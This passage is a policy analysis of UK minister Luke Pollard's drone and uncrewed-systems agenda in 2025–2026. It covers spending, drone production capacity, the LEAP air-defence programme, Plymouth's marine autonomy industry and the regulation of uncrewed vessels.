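On 9 September 2026 Pollard gave investors and technology companies at Mansion House what sounded like the opposite message. He said he did not want equipment in the armed forces if it "will not work in Ukraine", according to the text of *Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry Luke Pollard MP's speech*. He said Britain had to give up the "warm comfort blanket" of "polishing old things" and pretending they would protect the country.

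Taken literally, Pollard's rule would exclude much of what he had defended in July, since an aircraft carrier could not operate in Ukraine and nobody has tested the F-35 there. It would still allow some crewed jets, because Ukraine flies them and wants more. In July Pollard had mentioned a deal to supply Ukraine with Gripen fighters.

The two speeches fit together if "work in Ukraine" means surviving the conditions there, including heavy jamming, cheap attack drones and an enemy that adapts within weeks. The UK could then have a different mix of equipment from Ukraine's but hold each item to the same standard, which is probably what Pollard meant. *Luke Pollard MP, Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry, Speech*, from a conference at RUSI in November 2025, includes his remarks that not all of Ukraine's lessons were "directly comparable" and that there was normally one "to prove every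 argument". He preferred those that "challenge the status quo", and criticised Britain's romantic attachment to polishing old platforms. He returned to the phrase ten months later, so he probably believes it, despite having once campaigned to keep Albion and Bulwark.

He hasn't shown how he would apply the rule, and at Mansion House he named no equipment that failed it. The DIP, published ten weeks earlier, included £1.1 billion to upgrade Typhoon and keep it flying into the 2040s, and an official told Janes that the department was "spending like crazy" on the armoured vehicles Ajax, Boxer and Challenger 3. The reviewers thought armour helped soldiers survive drone attacks, which is a reason to buy these vehicles. But the rule is not yet much of a test if it excludes nothing in the current programme. Pollard could also use his July argument, that the UK is not Ukraine, to excuse almost any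 item that failed.

His written answers are less dramatic and less specific. In September 2025 he told an MP that the department had learned from "wired drone technology", as Allison reported, and that this would help it decide where to focus. The following March, in *Ukraine* (2026), he promised the "systematic integration" of Ukrainian experience into training, doctrine and planning. Three days later, in an answer published by the Ministry of Defence, he said the department's "learn and adapt" cycle had "accelerated exponentially". He did not say how long the cycle used to take or takes now.

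Wired drones show why that speed matters. Most small attack drones receive commands by radio, so jamming can cut them off from their pilots. A wired drone unwinds a fibre-optic cable as it flies and has no radio link to jam. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, describes how radio-controlled drones changed as well. In 2023 Ukraine's attack drones of this type mainly used two frequencies, 868 and 915 MHz. By 2025 they were spread between about 300 and 1,200 MHz, and neither side's jammers could cover the whole range along the front. A jammer built for those two frequencies would have worked in Ukraine in 2023 and missed many drones two years later. Equipment can therefore pass Pollard's test when the department orders it and fail by the time it arrives, unless someone keeps updating it.

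### How far to go

Molloy's figures strongly support going further on drones. Small drones account for an estimated 60 to 70% of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment and about 80% of battlefield casualties. They also provide 86% of Ukrainian commanders' targeting data. Ukraine used an average of about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Molloy considers this a lasting change in warfare.

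The UK's spending looks cautious by comparison. The UK has allotted £300 million to start developing an autonomous combat aircraft and £2.2 billion for new F-35s, according to *Over 4 billion invested in next generation fighter jet* (2026). It will spend another £8.6 billion designing and testing Tempest, which won't give the RAF any operational fighters within the four-year plan. If war could come within a few years, there is a good argument for moving some of that money to systems that could be ready in time. People can accept this argument without wanting an air force without pilots, and Pollard did not answer it in his July reply.

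The best argument against copying Ukraine is that drones cause most of the casualties there under particular conditions. The front is largely static, neither side controls the air, and Ukraine has sometimes run short of shells. The drones' share of casualties shows how much both armies rely on them, but not how they would compare with fully supplied artillery and a working air force. Molloy also warned that her findings are not universal and that each country must adapt them to its own circumstances.

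Nicholas Drummond, a commentator on the British Army, thinks the DIP's central mistake is to assume that large numbers of cheap autonomous systems can replace conventional strength. "Drones did not abolish mass. They raised its price," he wrote in *From a Vision to a Pathway* (2026). Drones can stop an attack or destroy a tank, but an army still needs protected soldiers to occupy a town, and more of them if drones are killing them faster. The SDR's own mix also depends on protection, since the crewed 20% has to survive to control the rest.

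Drummond's objection is strongest where the UK gives up crewed equipment before its uncrewed replacement exists. In RUSI's *Britain hopes drones will help it escape its defence-budget bind* (2026), Matthew Savill, RUSI's director of military sciences, called the emphasis on autonomy "a bold bet on technological solutions with no margin for error" if the technology is slow to buy and introduce. In combat aviation, Pollard's decision to keep the jets limits the damage if uncrewed aircraft fail or arrive late, but the RAF would still lack the extra aircraft it was counting on. The RAF has already cancelled one uncrewed fighter project. It ordered a prototype under Project Mosquito in 2021, to fly by 2023, but ended the project in 2022.

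## Buying and building drones, from factories to Plymouth's naval trials

The forces that Pollard describes will exist only if the department can pay for uncrewed systems in quantity and somebody can build them.

### The £4 billion and the £5 billion

On 2 June 2025, the day the SDR came out, the government announced a £5 billion technology package. Janes reported that £4 billion of it was for autonomous systems and £1 billion for directed energy weapons, such as lasers. The government's press release, *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, put the new money in the £4 billion at "more than £2 billion", so the department had presumably already planned to spend the rest.

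That November an MP asked how much of the £4 billion was still unallocated, "as a monetary figure". Pollard's answer of 27 November, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, contained no figure. He repeated the SDR's recommendation on autonomy and said the details would be in the DIP, which was "to be published this year" but came out seven months after his answer.

In June 2026, the department gave a partial account of its spending in *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation*. It had spent over £450 million on uncrewed systems since Labour took office almost two years earlier, including £300 million on research and development. That left roughly £150 million for everything else, including buying drones.

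The DIP then promised more than £5 billion over the four years to March 2030. This can't be added to the £4 billion, because the periods overlap and the announcements don't show how much of the first sum is included in the second. Janes' *UK DIP 2026* (2026) puts the department's capital budget, which includes equipment, at £125 billion for the same four years. Even if all the drone money is capital spending, it is about 4% of that budget.

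AI spending is harder to measure. Drone Wars UK counted over £5 billion for military AI systems in the DIP, and £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web, well above the £1 billion first promised. Pollard's constituency website, Luke Pollard MP (2026), lists £215 million to speed up the use of AI and protect against AI-enabled threats. The £5 billion figure is probably larger because it includes any programme with AI in it, while the £215 million covers only money set aside for AI.

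Individual orders are small. *British Army spends £16 million on 1,000 small drones* (Cawley, 2026) describes a purchase at £16,000 per drone. These are surveillance drones, which the Army hopes to get back. The Army's RAPSTONE programme is to receive an extra £50 million over 12 months for cheaper attack and interceptor drones, according to *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*. If these cost £1,000 each, which is only a guess, the money would buy 50,000, about as many as Ukraine uses in a week.

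### Production capacity or stockpiles

Pollard thinks production capacity is a better measure than the number of drones in store. In mid-2026 the Labour MP Derek Twigg asked him whether the department understood how many drones a war would require. Pollard said it did, but that large stockpiles did not always make sense because the technology changed so quickly. The UK Defence Journal reported that he instead wanted "the ability to produce millions of drones" and warned of shortages of motors, magnets and cameras.

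There is a good case for this. If enemy jamming makes a drone's radio useless within six months, an army that stores 100,000 drones has to refit or replace them twice a year, even in peacetime. An army that relies on a factory pays mainly for the current design. But a factory needs time to increase production. At Ukraine's rate of use, a force that waited three months for full production would be 600,000 drones short. Pollard said only that stockpiles did not "always" make sense, so he may accept the need to store enough drones for those first months.

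The shortages are a more serious problem. The UK Defence Journal pointed out that China dominates the processing of the rare earths used in high-performance magnets. If that supply stopped, a British assembly line could stop within weeks. One solution would be to stockpile the parts. Motors and magnets should go out of date more slowly than radios and software, so Pollard's argument against storing finished drones applies less to them. He told MPs that the department was working on the supply chain but did not describe how.

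Factories also need customers before a war starts. As armed forces minister, Al Carns told the Commons that the government was buying up to 5,400 drones in 2024 and would buy 8,000 in 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Uncrewed Defence Systems*. A plant built to make a million a year would use less than 1% of its capacity on the larger order. Its owner would have to lay off most of the workforce or never hire it, and suppliers would have little reason to expand. RUSI's *Cost, speed and scale* (2026) reproduces a comment to the Financial Times that the big drone companies were already on "relatively small contracts", which hampered their attempts to increase production.

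In *Minister Pollard speech at ADS Annual Dinner 2026*, an address to the aerospace and defence industry, Pollard (2026) acknowledged that "UK requirements alone won't sustain the industrial base we need." He asked companies to design for export from the start. Ukraine is another source of orders. Allison reports in *Britain accelerating military drone production* that, according to Carns, the government bought 10,000 drones in 2024 and the figure had since risen to 100,000, which were going to Ukraine. Orders on that scale could keep production lines busy while Ukrainian soldiers find faults in the drones. But Carns did not say how many of the drones were British-made, and the orders may shrink when the war ends.

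Carns gave those numbers while defending the government's record, but he had resigned by the time he warned about drone production in November 2026. A day after that warning, Martin (2026) asked in *Drones Have Changed The Face Of Warfare*, a feature for PoliticsHome's magazine, whether "internal battles" in the ministry were stalling progress. The industry body Autonomous UK complained about inadequate funding and out-of-date regulations, according to Forces News' *UK falling behind in drone tech and more investment is needed*, though its members would gain from more funding and less regulation. Shephard's *UK air focus* found that the UK has Europe's third-largest market for military drones but spends little for the size of its economy, especially compared with the Baltic and eastern European states, which are closer to Russia and have more reason to hurry.

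No direct reply from the ministry to Carns has turned up. The closest is an earlier written answer, dated 27 March 2026, in which the ministry said it was "committed to enhancing the UK's drone manufacturing capacity" and mentioned investment in research and development (UK Parliament, 2026). Research funding helps companies design drones, but they need orders to keep production lines open.

### Changing how the department buys

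The main plan for industry is the Defence Industrial Strategy, which Healey presented to the Commons on 8 September 2025. Pollard inherited it, having been industry minister for a few days at most. Under the strategy, the department gives priority to British-based businesses and shares its purchasing plans five years ahead so that companies can "invest with confidence", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Defence Industrial Strategy*. Advance notice could help with the problem of empty factories, provided the department then buys what it listed.

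Pollard defines "British" broadly. In his January speech he told companies that "if you've got a British postcode, you are a British company". A foreign manufacturer can therefore qualify by opening a plant in the UK, which brings jobs and gives the forces a nearby supplier but does little to reduce reliance on imported magnets.

The Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon is meant to help companies develop and test drones and get them to the forces in weeks. Dan Jarvis, then Defence Secretary, opened the 545,000-square-foot site on 12 June 2026. Pollard had referred to a recommendation that the centre begin initial operations by February 2026, according to UK Defence Journal's *Plans to boost UK drone capability*. The centre may still have met that date, because it could have started work before the site opened.

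Pollard has also promised small and medium-sized firms more of the department's money, with a target of a 50% increase by summer 2028, from about £5 billion to £7.5 billion. The target covers every kind of supplier, so the department could meet it without buying more drones. Two other commitments are more relevant to drones. Pollard said the department had ringfenced 10% of its equipment budget for novel technologies, and UK Defence Innovation, its innovation body, has at least £400 million a year. In January he opened an office to guide small firms through the system. He also said that the "old cost-plus culture has to go", meaning contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs and add a profit, which give the supplier little reason to keep costs down.

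Private investors are supposed to provide the rest. At Mansion House in September, Pollard said the country needed to build more capacity now and could not just wait for defence budgets to rise over the next ten years. The DIP had announced a Defence Investment Unit to deal with investors. Pollard promised a finance strategy after the autumn budget and an investment summit in December.

His best example was Kraken, which makes uncrewed boats. In May 2026 it was among 13 start-ups that won contracts under a scheme to find the next billion-dollar defence company, and it has since raised $175 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The contracts were worth up to £4 million, so private investors put in far more than the department did. But Kraken had also received money from the British Business Bank and investment funds backed by the government and NATO. Private finance can get a factory built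 a few years earlier, but the department still has to place the orders.

### LEAP, a purchase in phases

On 20 February 2026 the UK, France, Germany, Italy and Poland announced Low-Cost Effectors and Autonomous Platforms (LEAP), a joint effort to develop cheaper weapons, starting with a lightweight one that can shoot down drones and missiles from the ground. A defender who shoots down cheap drones with expensive missiles can run out of missiles or money before the attacker runs out of drones. In March Russia launched more than 200 drones a day at Ukraine.

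Pollard explained the timetable in three written answers that Parallel Parliament reproduces. On 6 March he said companies could be manufacturing the chosen designs "from 2027". On 24 March he said the UK's concept demonstration phase, in which firms show that their ideas work, would finish by the end of 2026. A week later he said each country would then select companies, and a multilateral phase would follow. The five governments would decide only after that whether to go on to a full demonstration and manufacture.

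The UK was the first of the five to award contracts. In July it gave £3.16 million to three small or medium-sized companies, Frankenberg Technologies, Greenjets and Cambridge Aerospace, according to *UK leads Europe with contracts for low-cost air defence systems*. The department had only recently heard of Cambridge Aerospace, and this supports Pollard's claim that the department is looking beyond its usual suppliers. Greenjets expected to begin demonstration trials later in the year.

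The Ministry of Defence went from an announcement to contracts in under five months, which is quick by its standards. But the contracts average about £1 million each, which might pay for prototypes and trials but not a production line. The 2027 date also looks optimistic. The five governments would have to compare the winners of five national competitions, agree on designs and complete a full demonstration, all within about a year. Each government will have reasons to prefer the companies it has already paid. The three British winners have promised to build manufacturing capacity in the UK, although any decision to manufacture comes at the end of the process.

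### Plymouth and the uncrewed Navy

Pollard's largest ambition for uncrewed systems is at sea. In May 2026 he told a naval conference that the Royal Navy could grow into a "1,000-ship navy" and that he wanted "most of those platforms to be uncrewed", according to Naval News' *Drones Can Underpin Real-world Ops Today and 1,000-ship Navy Tomorrow*. He complained that Britain had been "locked in" to counting crewed ships for far too long. As evidence that this was changing, he cited a £115 million package, including mine-hunting drones, for a possible mission to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. He said that a few years earlier people would have expected crewed ships to do that job.

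A target of 1,000 ships is no better a measure than the one he criticised, because the Navy could reach it with small boats and still be unable to replace a frigate. Pollard (2026) says in *Uncrewed Systems* that the Navy has ordered 20 uncrewed boats for £12.3 million under Project Beehive, for training, operations and development. At that price, about £615,000 each, the £1.5 billion the DIP gives the "Hybrid Navy" would buy more than 2,400. It would buy far fewer of the larger vessels the Navy wants for carrying missiles and hunting submarines in the North Atlantic.

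Pollard wants much of this industry in Plymouth. In June 2025, Maria Eagle announced the city as the National Centre for Marine Autonomy. According to Luke Pollard MP's *Plymouth announced as the National Centre for Marine Autonomy* (2025), he had campaigned for this designation since his election in 2017. If so, uncrewed vessels are the one part of drone policy that he was promoting long before he became a minister. At the event, Pollard argued that the SDR had created military demand for marine autonomy and that the city's companies were already doing cutting-edge work. The University of Plymouth quoted him as saying, "There is a place for investment and that's Plymouth." According to his website, the city had 21% of national employment in marine autonomy.

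Plymouth has unusually good places to test uncrewed vessels. Smart Sound, a range for autonomous marine technology, extends out from the city, and the university has a fleet of research vessels and a centre for operating them remotely. The National Physical Laboratory's *New maritime autonomy sensor test range* describes a further set of sensors in Plymouth Sound. The ministry and the naval base helped place the first of these on a fort in the breakwater. The scientists want a live digital model of the traffic there to help them check whether an uncrewed vessel can move safely among ferries and yachts.

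The German defence technology company Helsing has opened a factory in Plymouth to build the SG-1 Fathom, an underwater glider that can help find submarines. Helsing says its software can tell apart vessels of the same class, and do so up to 40 times faster than human operators, Janes reported. The company has tested the glider in Scotland, Western Australia and the Western Approaches, the stretch of Atlantic off south-west Britain. The factory opened with 30 staff and plans for 50, according to Resilience Media's *Helsing opens its first UK 'Resilience Factory' to build maritime tech*. Rayo's *First UK factory developing AI and drones for the navy opens* reports that it is just outside Pollard's constituency, in that of the Conservative MP Rebecca Smith.

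The Defence Industrial Strategy set aside £250 million of public money for "growth deals" in five areas. Plymouth was to be in the first phase (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In April 2026 the city and the wider South West received £50 million. The deal pays for waterfront laboratories and 60 new courses, and sets up a Marine Autonomy Trials Authority to help companies test their vessels, according to *£50 million boost for defence businesses in Plymouth and the South West*.

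Pollard is a local MP whose city benefits from this policy and also the minister responsible for the defence industry. Other ministers made the main announcements. Healey named the five areas, and Lord Coaker awarded the £50 million at an event that Pollard attended (Stephenson, 2026, *£50 million defence deal for Plymouth*). But Pollard signed the answer that the Ministry of Defence published in September 2025 on how it had chosen the areas. The criteria he listed included their existing defence industry, strategic importance and potential for growth. A month later he said there had been no specific consultation of MPs in the chosen areas. He was not asked either time whether he had taken part in the choice or stood aside, and he did not say.

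The Ministerial Code forbids conflicts between a minister's public duties and private interests. The *List of Ministers' Interests* (2026) explains that ministers declare relevant interests, including constituency ones, to their department's permanent secretary, who may advise them to withdraw from a decision. Sir Laurie Magnus, the government's independent adviser on standards, wrote in April 2026 that he was content that ministers across the government had resolved any conflicts or were resolving them. Pollard's entry in the MPs' register, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Luke Pollard* (2026), includes £376.80 worth of items from the defence company Babcock and £1,788 worth of space from the University of Plymouth, both for a summer school he ran for young people.

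Plymouth's £50 million is exactly a fifth of the fund, so the size of the deal does not suggest special treatment. But Plymouth was the only city chosen, alongside South Yorkshire, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its naval base and test ranges alone make a reasonable case for choosing it, and the department could strengthen that case by publishing how each area scored.

### Rules for vessels without crews

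Companies in Plymouth say that regulation is holding them back. Smith told the Commons that the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's workboat code was hampering tests at Turnchapel Wharf, in her constituency, and that firms there were struggling to get licences, according to Westminster Brief. The Society of Maritime Industries complained that officials apply the same requirements whatever the risk, even to vessels much less dangerous than crewed ones. The complaint is fair for rules that protect a crew, but uncrewed boats still need rules to prevent collisions because they can hit other vessels.

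The Navy has more legal freedom than the companies because it operates its uncrewed vessels under the department's own maritime regulations, while a company testing a prototype for sale may need a civilian licence. In *Defence Safety Authority*, his answer of 18 October 2025, Pollard (2025) said the Defence Maritime Regulator was developing several options for using the Navy's freedoms to support marine autonomy. The regulator was working with the coastguard agency and would present the options "for consideration by April 2026".

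A wider review of regulation began in February, but Pollard has not announced a choice between the options. On 16 April an MPs' committee considered a proposed clause, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Part 16D* (2026), that would let the department designate areas of sea for drone operations. The clause referred to unmanned aircraft, so it would not obviously have helped anyone testing a boat. On 8 July Pollard told MPs that the Regulating for Growth Bill would "greatly assist" testing through sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies run limited trials under relaxed rules, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*.

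Later in 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty asked what progress the department had made since July on regulating and classifying uncrewed surface vessels. Pollard replied that work was continuing with the regulator to "implement and inform the current regulatory and classification framework", Allison reported. He did not mention the options due in April, and the word "current" suggests that the department had not yet replaced the framework.
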